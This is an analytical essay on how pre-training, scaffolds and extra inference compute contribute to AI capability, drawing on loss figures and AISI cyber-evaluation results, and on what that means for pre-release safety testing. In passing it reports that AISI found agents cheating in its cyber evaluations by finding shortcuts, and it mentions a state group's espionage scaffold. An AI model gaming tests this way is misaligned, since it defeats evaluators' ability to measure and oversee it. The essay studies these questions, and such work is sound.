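The newest support for this view came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models, in the hope that developers would use loss as a common measure for safety limits. To calculate loss, an evaluator shows the model a text it has not trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the evaluator looks up how likely the model thought "chocolate" was after the first three words. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

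$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the average, and a probability of 10% contributes 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is $e^L$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two follow from the formula:

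| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

The gain from 40% to 47% compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a difference of 0.15 per token makes the better model about $e^{15}$, or three million, times more likely to produce exactly that passage.

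In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's measurements of loss for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. Reaching 0.70 would take another five months at the later rate.

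A power law alone would not produce this pattern. If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, loss under the formula falls by a slightly smaller amount each year. So either OpenAI's training compute began to grow much faster, or its methods and data improved, or something is wrong with the measurement.

#### Catching up, or a problem with the measurement

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw gives a less dramatic explanation than a new era of pre-training. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once, with plenty of unused compute. The timing fits OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep slope is a one-off catch-up and should soon flatten.

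The early part of the record supports this reading. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or roughly 0.08 in total, which is the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The slow early slope is therefore an average of one sharp improvement and a long plateau. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and renewed improvement with GPT-5.3.

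The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but doubtful. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and this may have distorted the curve. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000. Each token then contains more text on average, so an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 1.01. If OpenAI did not correct for an effect like this, its pre-training improved more during the plateau than the figures suggest.

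OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The set consists of code, so a developer who added more code to the training data could lower this loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own curve, which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

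#### What the record does to the case for non-model gains

In a June 2026 preprint, Goemans and colleagues wrote that non-model gains are becoming more prominent because scaling pre-training compute "alone accounts for less of the overall capability gain". OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 fit that claim well. Its models became far more capable while their loss barely moved, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than lower loss.

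Capability gains made while pre-training stalls need not be mostly non-model gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. Reinforcement learning still counts as training the base model, so a stall in pre-training can shift progress to another stage of training and leave the developer with as much control as before.

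The evidence from 2026 goes against this view, since pre-training is improving quickly again. The claim about pre-training compute "alone" might still hold, because better data can also lower loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using typical recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds at the frontier, compute alone may well explain a shrinking share of progress. But better data is used to train the model, so this doesn't support the argument that capability is moving outside the model.

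The rapid fall in loss has not yet produced a matching jump in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss figures break from their earlier trend but two capability indexes, one of them from Epoch AI, do not. In a note that has had less review than METR's usual reports, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If they are right, loss measures how well a model predicts text but not how well it uses those extra tokens, which is a partly separate skill.

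The best available estimate of the split comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can measure their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among reasoning models with the same pre-training loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise over time about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress in these models came from something other than lower loss. That half includes gains from standard post-training, so the share from non-model gains is smaller, perhaps much smaller. But the index is built from ordinary benchmark runs, so it leaves out any gains users later get from better scaffolds or private data. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

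### Gains outside the model are growing

Goemans and colleagues are less interested in the exact split than in its consequences for safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies do it.
2. Safety work and regulation have therefore concentrated on those companies and their models. Developers test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, mostly before release, and some laws single out models by the compute used in training.
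3. This arrangement works only if developers can find a model's dangerous abilities in time and do something about them.
4. Non-model gains add capability after those tests, at low cost compared with pre-training, and in ways the developer can't fully predict.
5. As the gains grow, measures tied to the model's own capability profile cover less of the risk.

They call such measures model-level governance. They want to keep it and add other kinds of oversight, so evidence that the base model still matters a great deal doesn't refute their position.

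#### Three ways to fail

Goemans and colleagues list three developments that would weaken model-level governance. The first is "elicitation failure". Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, and it fails when the developer can't bring out capabilities that others later will. For example, a developer might test a model for a few weeks with its own scaffold, and an outside firm might build a better scaffold after release, as Poetiq did for Gemini 3 Pro.

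"Mitigation failure" happens when the developer knows about a dangerous ability but can't prevent its use. Open-weight models are the clearest example. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

A capability overhang consists of the abilities that a released model already makes possible but nobody has yet drawn out of it. "Overhang cost" is a rise in the expected harm from missing such an ability. If a developer always has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking a serious ability, society can live with those odds when the worst ability within reach is writing convincing spam, but they are alarming when it is help with making a pathogen. Model-level governance can therefore get weaker even when testing gets no worse, because the models have become strong enough for a missed ability to do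 serious harm.

Their paper focuses on elicitation failure. It argues that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient", not that it can't work.

#### Growing, cheap and hard to foresee

Besides the smaller share of pre-training compute, Goemans and colleagues give another reason to expect non-model gains to grow, which is that better base models make more elaborate systems possible. A scaffold with dozens of tools and several cooperating agents helps only if the model is strong enough to use it. They think simple tools and prompts may add less as models improve, but complex systems may add more. Those who think training determines capability can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, since it makes the value of the scaffold depend on the model.

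Each kind of gain causes a different problem for the developer. Extra inference lets a smaller model match a larger one within limits, so someone who can't get past a leading model's safeguards may run an open-weight model for longer instead. A scaffold takes skill to build, but anyone can copy it once its design is public. Restricted assets are the hardest to test for, but few actors hold them, so asset gain is a narrower threat to model-level governance.

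As an example of misuse, Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in the autumn of 2025 and used it for espionage. The case shows that capable adversaries build such scaffolds. It is weaker evidence of elicitation failure, because Goemans and colleagues don't show that the group elicited abilities that Anthropic's tests had missed.

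#### Ord on inference scaling

Much of the historical argument comes from Ord. Goemans and colleagues cite Ord's 2025 writing for the claims that pre-training compute explains less of recent progress and that inference scaling was important to the success of reasoning models. Those models appeared in late 2024, after reports that progress from pre-training had stalled. On this account, the industry found another way to turn computing power into capability, by using more of it each time someone runs the model.

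The change matters because training is a one-time cost for the developer, while inference costs money on every task. Suppose a developer could reach a certain level of performance either by spending another $200 million on training or by running the existing model longer, at an extra $5 per task (both figures are invented). Running the model longer is cheaper for fewer than 40 million tasks. A company serving the general public would soon pass that point, but someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software never would. Inference gains are therefore most attractive for rare and valuable tasks, which include many that worry safety researchers.

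Ord has also argued that the costs of AI are rising exponentially, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. Non-model gains are cheap compared with pre-training a frontier model, but an individual attempt at a task can still be expensive. If each advance in ability needs far more compute per task, these gains may become too expensive to continue.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite position. A commenter on the post suggested testing this by comparing how quickly the cost of a task doubles with how quickly the length of the tasks doubles. Say a system does a one-hour task for $10. If cost and length both double three times, it does an eight-hour task for $80, which is still $10 per hour of human work replaced. If cost doubles six times in the same period, the eight-hour task costs $640,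 or $80 an hour, and people eventually become the cheaper option. Even if Redwood Research is right, inference gains could still be large, but the cost of inference would not be a growing share of the value of the work.

#### The floor and the ceiling

Goemans and colleagues argue that more people become able to do dangerous things "as the floor of accessible capabilities rises", though they grant that the highest level of capability may stay with the best models. This is their answer to the objection that base models still limit what any scaffold can do.

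Suppose, on an invented scale, that some kind of cyberattack requires a score of 65. The best closed model scores 90, or 100 in a good scaffold, and a free open-weight model scores 50, or 70 in the same scaffold. The scaffold therefore makes the attack available to anyone with the free model, when before only the closed model could support it. Someone who looks only at the frontier will miss this and conclude that the model determines capability, because the closed model leads by a wide margin with or without the scaffold.

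This is a good reply to the claim that only frontier models matter, but it doesn't show that the floor rises because of non-model gains. Open-weight models also improve because their developers train them better. If next year's open-weight model scores 70 without a scaffold, the floor has risen just as far, and the problem for model-level governance is the ordinary one of open weights. To measure how much non-model gains contribute, researchers would have to track the same weak model over time as outsiders find better ways to use it.

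### Capability belongs to the combination

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues put the emphasis elsewhere. After analysing a public leaderboard that runs the same models in different scaffolds, they conclude that in some cases it makes almost as much sense to ask which scaffold somebody is using as which model. On this view "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%" is an incomplete sentence, much like "the car does 40 miles to the gallon" with no mention of speed or load. The complete statement is a function of at least three things:

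$$s = f(m, h, b)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $m$ the model, $h$ the scaffold and $b$ the budget. Restricted assets would add a fourth.

People who talk about "the model's capability" have to turn this function into a single number. They can fix a standard scaffold and budget, as most benchmarks do, use the conditions under which people will use the model, or look for the best score under any conditions. Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the scaffold people will actually deploy if a leaderboard is meant to predict typical performance, and trying several scaffolds and keeping the best result if it is meant to find the maximum.

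For safety the maximum is the natural choice, but nobody can measure it directly. Every test gives a lower bound, because a scaffold nobody has written yet might do better. A more useful quantity limits the search to what somebody can afford:

$$\max_{h,\,b\,:\;\text{cost}(h,b)\,\le\,R} f(m,h,b)$$

where $R$ stands for the resources of a particular user. The same model then has one capability in the hands of a hobbyist and a higher one in the hands of an intelligence agency. Goemans and colleagues make a similar suggestion when they propose that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time.

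#### When a single number is good enough

If models did not interact with scaffolds or budgets, the function would split into two parts:

$$f(m,h,b) = g(m) + k(h,b)$$

The better model would then be better in every scaffold and at every budget, and $g(m)$ could fairly count as the model's own capability. Gundlach and colleagues compare such improvements to a rising tide. They think most algorithmic progress works this way, since a faster method for a standard calculation inside the network helps almost every model. Scaffolds often don't work this way, because the same change can help one model and harm another. A model that ranks twentieth in one scaffold might rank third in another.

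The rate of progress can also depend on the conditions under which models are tested. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives the model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such restricted settings. If so, the difference in results comes from training, which prepared the models for some conditions and not for others. Epoch AI also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

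Focusing on combinations is difficult in practice, because there are a few dozen leading models but an unlimited number of scaffolds, and a developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of those scaffolds exist. Someone who believes that training determines capability could accept the formula and still say that $g(m)$ is accurate enough for that decision. This is true on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same ranking across scaffolds on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the order changed considerably on most of the benchmarks.

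Their evidence also concerns differences between systems rather than what drives progress over time. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, but they say they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are improving. Scaffolds could account for most of the difference between two products on sale today even if training accounts for most of the difference between today's products and those of 2023. Part of the dispute between the views comes from mixing up these two comparisons.

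### Where the views part

The remaining disagreements are partly about facts and partly about policy:

1. How much does more computing time per task add, and where does the improvement stop?
2. How much do scaffolds and tools add to the same model? The argument for training needs these effects to be modest, or at least similar from one model to the next.
3. Do better models make the gains unnecessary? A new model may do unaided what its predecessor needed an elaborate scaffold to do, or it may get more out of the scaffold than its predecessor could.
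4. Who can obtain the gains? The argument about a rising floor depends on their reaching people who have neither a frontier model nor a large budget.
5. Can tests before release anticipate them? Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee everything, but a test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful if its likely error is known.
6. Should rules apply to models, to the systems people build on them, to the companies involved or to the computing services that run them? Those who think training decides have little reason to look beyond the model and its developer. If capability depends on the combination, a rule aimed only at the model leaves out part of what makes a system dangerous.

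## How much more computing time per task adds

Giving a model more computation per task can improve its performance a lot or hardly at all. The best evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran experiments with very large token budgets in 2026. In one of them, McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget tenfold raised scores on expert-level mathematics by about 12 percentage points, while increasing it 600-fold raised scores on medical conversations by a third of a point.

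### What the extra tokens do

The simplest way to use more computation is to reason for longer. A model that writes out its working can split a problem into steps, notice a contradiction and go back. How long this keeps helping depends on the model's training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) imagines a model that used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any task during reinforcement learning. If it resembles OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, raising the limit to a million tokens will add nothing. Some newer models keep improving with far more tokens than they used in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks AI companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

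Tillman describes it with two numbers. Both start from $N$, an amount of compute per task high enough that tasks at or below it account for 99% of the compute spent in training. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which extra compute stops helping. The slope, $p$, compares the actual gain beyond $N$ with the gain that the earlier trend predicts:

$$p = \frac{s(x) - f(N)}{f(x) - f(N)}$$

Here $f$ is a curve fitted to the scores up to $N$, and $s(x)$ is the actual score with compute $x$. If the curve predicts a rise from 50 to 60 but the model only reaches 57, the slope is 0.7. Outsiders can rarely calculate either number because they don't know how much compute the developer used on each training task.

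Another option is to let the model attempt the same task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q$ at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and twenty give 88%, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, because a model often repeats its mistakes on the same problem. Someone also has to pick out the right attempt, which is easy if the task is to recover a password and hard if it is to advise a patient. Taking the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

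Feedback makes repeated attempts more useful, because the model can learn from a failure instead of starting again. For example, an agent can run its program and use the error message to narrow down where to look next. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that extra compute helps most on tasks where the agent can get feedback by running code or testing an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

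Long runs also need a way to continue past the limit of the context window. One way is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Their token budgets count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its record at every step. A hundred steps with a 100,000-token record would therefore use ten million tokens even if the model wrote very little.

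### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes a joint test with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security abilities of AI models. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released in November 2025 and on older ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or a similar method. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while the older ones gained less.

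AISI's success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. As a hypothetical example, if each doubling added three points, gaining another 15 would take 32 times as many tokens.

Single runs were still cheap. The average AISI run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. A full evaluation costs far more because it needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

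Both organisations also calculated the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it first fell as the budget grew, because small budgets produced almost no successes, then rose as more of the money went to attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker who wants a low cost per success would therefore stop earlier than an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do.

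AISI says its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. In July 2026 it also reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives an agent more time to find a shortcut, so some late successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

### Seven benchmarks and 12 models

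McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. They ran three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold and ten attempts at every task. They also reused AISI's data on two sets of cyber tasks, which brought the total to 12 models. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the largest budget they tried. The last column spreads the gain evenly over that range to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

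| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
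| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points looks small mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third. The gain on FrontierMath is the least certain because it was measured on only 12 problems and varied between models by nearly as much as its average.

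AISI's July post reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The two results are compatible because the post starts at one million tokens, the paper starts at the top of the usual range, and most of the improvement comes between those two points. The post also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. This is presumably a relative increase, since the average score rose by only 12 points over the whole range from 64,000 to five million tokens.

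#### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, at the largest budget, the score is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, and most later ones kept improving. On HealthBench, every model was flat before 16,000 tokens.

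A model's results can level off with more computing time because it is stuck or because it has already done most of the task. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Of the five models tested on it, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have stopped improving because it was stuck, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

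Newer models usually gained more from a large budget. On all six benchmarks that allow this comparison, they solved tasks that their predecessors couldn't. They also solved such tasks more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, though AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

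The gap between model generations can be very large. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

#### What feedback adds

In these experiments, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a second model stopped the run after three consecutive answers with the same meaning. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer was saved.

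Further submissions helped on every benchmark, but feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where they added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. The large effect on the exam is the least realistic, since someone who could tell the model whether its answer was right would rarely need the model to answer the question. Programmers can often check the model's answers by running tests.

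All these scores give credit if any submission in a run was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall.

### One long run or ten short ones

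A serial run spends the whole budget on a single line of work, so the agent can explore, correct its mistakes and build on earlier steps. A parallel approach divides the same budget between separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, best one counts | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
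|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. A short question needs few tokens, but an agent repairing a large program may use a million before it makes its first useful change.

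The ten-run figures assume that somebody can recognise the best attempt. This is often reasonable for code but usually not for medical advice, so HealthBench's 28-point rise reflects how much the answers vary more than the advice a patient would receive. The rise does show that the benchmark's flat curve applies to longer runs, and that a system could still improve if it had a good way of choosing between answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could do some of this choosing on some benchmarks.

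On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is uncertain because it rests on only six models, but it fits Tillman's view that developers are getting better at making long runs productive.

### Time horizons and the speed of progress

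The token budget also affects time horizons. AISI calculates these at an 80% success rate, while METR usually uses 50%. In the July post, one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

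AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Token use rises much faster under this rule than under the fitted exponent, which implies at most 60 times as many tokens for a one-hour task as for a one-minute task. Results on The Last Ones fit the exponent better. The task would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per hour of human work.

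If newer models benefit more from large budgets, progress looks faster at those budgets. AISI reports that the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The doubling times appear in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, and the earlier figure of 4.7 months comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

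| AISI estimate | Models | Token budget | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
| July 2026 | Past year | 2.5 million | 67 to 91 days (2.2 to 3.0 months) |
| July 2026 | Past year | 50 million | 40 to 50 days (1.3 to 1.6 months) |

The larger budget explains only part of the threefold difference in the rate of progress between the first and last rows. The first two rows use the same budget but still differ by a factor of about 1.8 because they cover different models. The February estimate includes older models and predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both far exceeded the earlier trend. The larger budget accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

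Other estimates are closer to the slower figure. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using a budget of two million tokens.

The estimates at 50 million tokens are also the least reliable. When AISI published the 4.7-month figure, the longest task in its suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon depends on extrapolating past the data. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. AISI said then that it couldn't calculate horizons without the cap because success rates were too high. AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates.

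If the numbers are roughly right, the larger budget raises the frontier horizon from two hours to 14, or about 2.8 doublings. At the July rate for the smaller budget, new models would take six to eight months to produce the same gain.

### Where more compute added little

As on HealthBench, returns were weak on a defensive security test in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026). Agents had to search a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a gain of 0.9 points (95% confidence interval: −4.9 to +6.9). On offensive tasks, the same model rose from 76% to 86% when its limit went from $0.80 to $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends more on disciplined searching than on the size of the budget.

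Their figures suggest only that raising a limit does nothing for an agent that stops making progress long before reaching it, which doesn't rule out defence benefiting from compute. The run with the doubled limit cost $39 in total, against $44 for the other, so the agent didn't use the extra money. In the lower-limit run, no points came from attempts that cost more than $0.80. A separate cap on messages also stopped 14 of the 93 attempts at the higher limit, which may have lowered the score. GPT-5.5 gained about seven points on the same defensive questions when it could spend more than $0.80.

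Agents that train other models seem to reach a ceiling too. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten hours to improve a small language model and tracked the tokens it used. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer in the best run, which is within the noise.

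The ceiling seems to come from how the agent works. In a larger set of records, agents changed their basic training strategy between only 2.1% of consecutive training runs, and otherwise kept adjusting their first idea. Lim and colleagues then took one run on each of three benchmarks, went back to a point in the middle, and told the agent to switch to a strategy they named. With the same remaining budget, the agent scored higher than it had in the original run every time, by up to 17 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, it kept its strategy. These experiments are small, with one such comparison per benchmark, but they suggest that a better decision at the right moment can improve results more than millions of extra tokens.

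### Trading training compute for run-time compute

If a cheaper model can match a better one by working for longer, the compute used in training becomes a poorer guide to what a system can do. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this with public benchmark results, in a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one group of models needed about 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%. Models with a tenth of their training compute needed 1.6 million. These seem to be totals for the whole test, not for each question, but the ratio is what matters:

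$$\log_{10}\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} \approx \log_{10} 14.4 \approx 1.2$$

Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the numbers support only about 1.2 (a factor of 14). The lower figure still agrees with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more compute at run time.

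Counting tokens probably overstates the extra run-time compute, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token. In compute-optimal training, a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have about a third of the parameters, so using 14 times the tokens would take only four or five times the run-time compute. Many developers depart from this rule, so the true figure varies.

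Using more tokens can substitute for more training compute only until scores stop rising. This happened at every level of training compute in the data, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Scores also flatten in every half-year of releases, although the number of tokens that models can use productively has mostly grown. Ord had worried that longer runs might make a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP perform like one trained with $10^{27}$, or 1,000 times more training compute. The data support a substitution of about 10 times and provide no evidence for 1,000 times.

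Extra tokens also seem to substitute least well for training compute on hard tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, the test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which is easier, the smaller model gained more. Each comparison uses only two effort settings per model, so the ratios are rough.

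This ceiling doesn't necessarily apply to every kind of system. Ruiloba Portilla had little data, relied on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and looked at single runs of a few benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics. The analysis doesn't cover repeated attempts with selection, or long cyber tasks, where AISI's curves were still rising at 50 million tokens.

Developers can also use run-time compute to improve the next model, by running the current one at length on hard problems, keeping the good solutions and training the next model to produce them more directly. Ord has described how this could become a loop in which each model helps to train a better one. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, since the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling by a median factor of 73 a year, but has no direct evidence that any company is running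 one. The resulting improvement would count as a base-model gain, even though it came from extra run-time compute.

### Do larger tasks simply need more tokens?

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates inference scaling from the increase in token use that comes with longer tasks. A person takes more time over a week's work than an hour's work without trying any harder, and an AI system likewise uses more tokens on longer tasks even if it is no less efficient. Greenblatt therefore measures the AI's cost as a share of the cost of having a person do the same task, and counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from a rise in that share.

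AISI's results give this view some support, since token use grew no faster than human time in its tasks. At the frontier, a budget of 2.5 million tokens gave a two-hour horizon, or 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. A budget of 50 million gave a 14-hour horizon, or about 3.6 million tokens per hour. So with a budget 20 times larger, the horizon was seven times longer and the agent used nearly three times as many tokens per hour of human work. This rough calculation assumes the agent spent its whole budget, which is often untrue.

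Running a model also still costs far less than paying a person. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the 20 hours an expert would need for The Last Ones would cost $3,000. AISI's most expensive run in the March study, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost less than $60. At that price, a model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 did on The Last Ones, would cost about $200 per success.

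Ord replied to Greenblatt that METR's data differ from this picture. At low budgets, some models' time horizons seem to grow much faster than spending, perhaps as its fifth power, whereas Greenblatt expected them to grow in proportion to it. This would strengthen the case for treating that range separately. But the curves of successive OpenAI models often cross, so a newer model can cost more than an older one for tasks of some lengths. The budget at which a model gives the best value also seems to be rising, even per hour of human work. Ord agreed that there may be a harmless kind of inference scaling and a problematic kind, but doubted that Greenblatt had distinguished them correctly.

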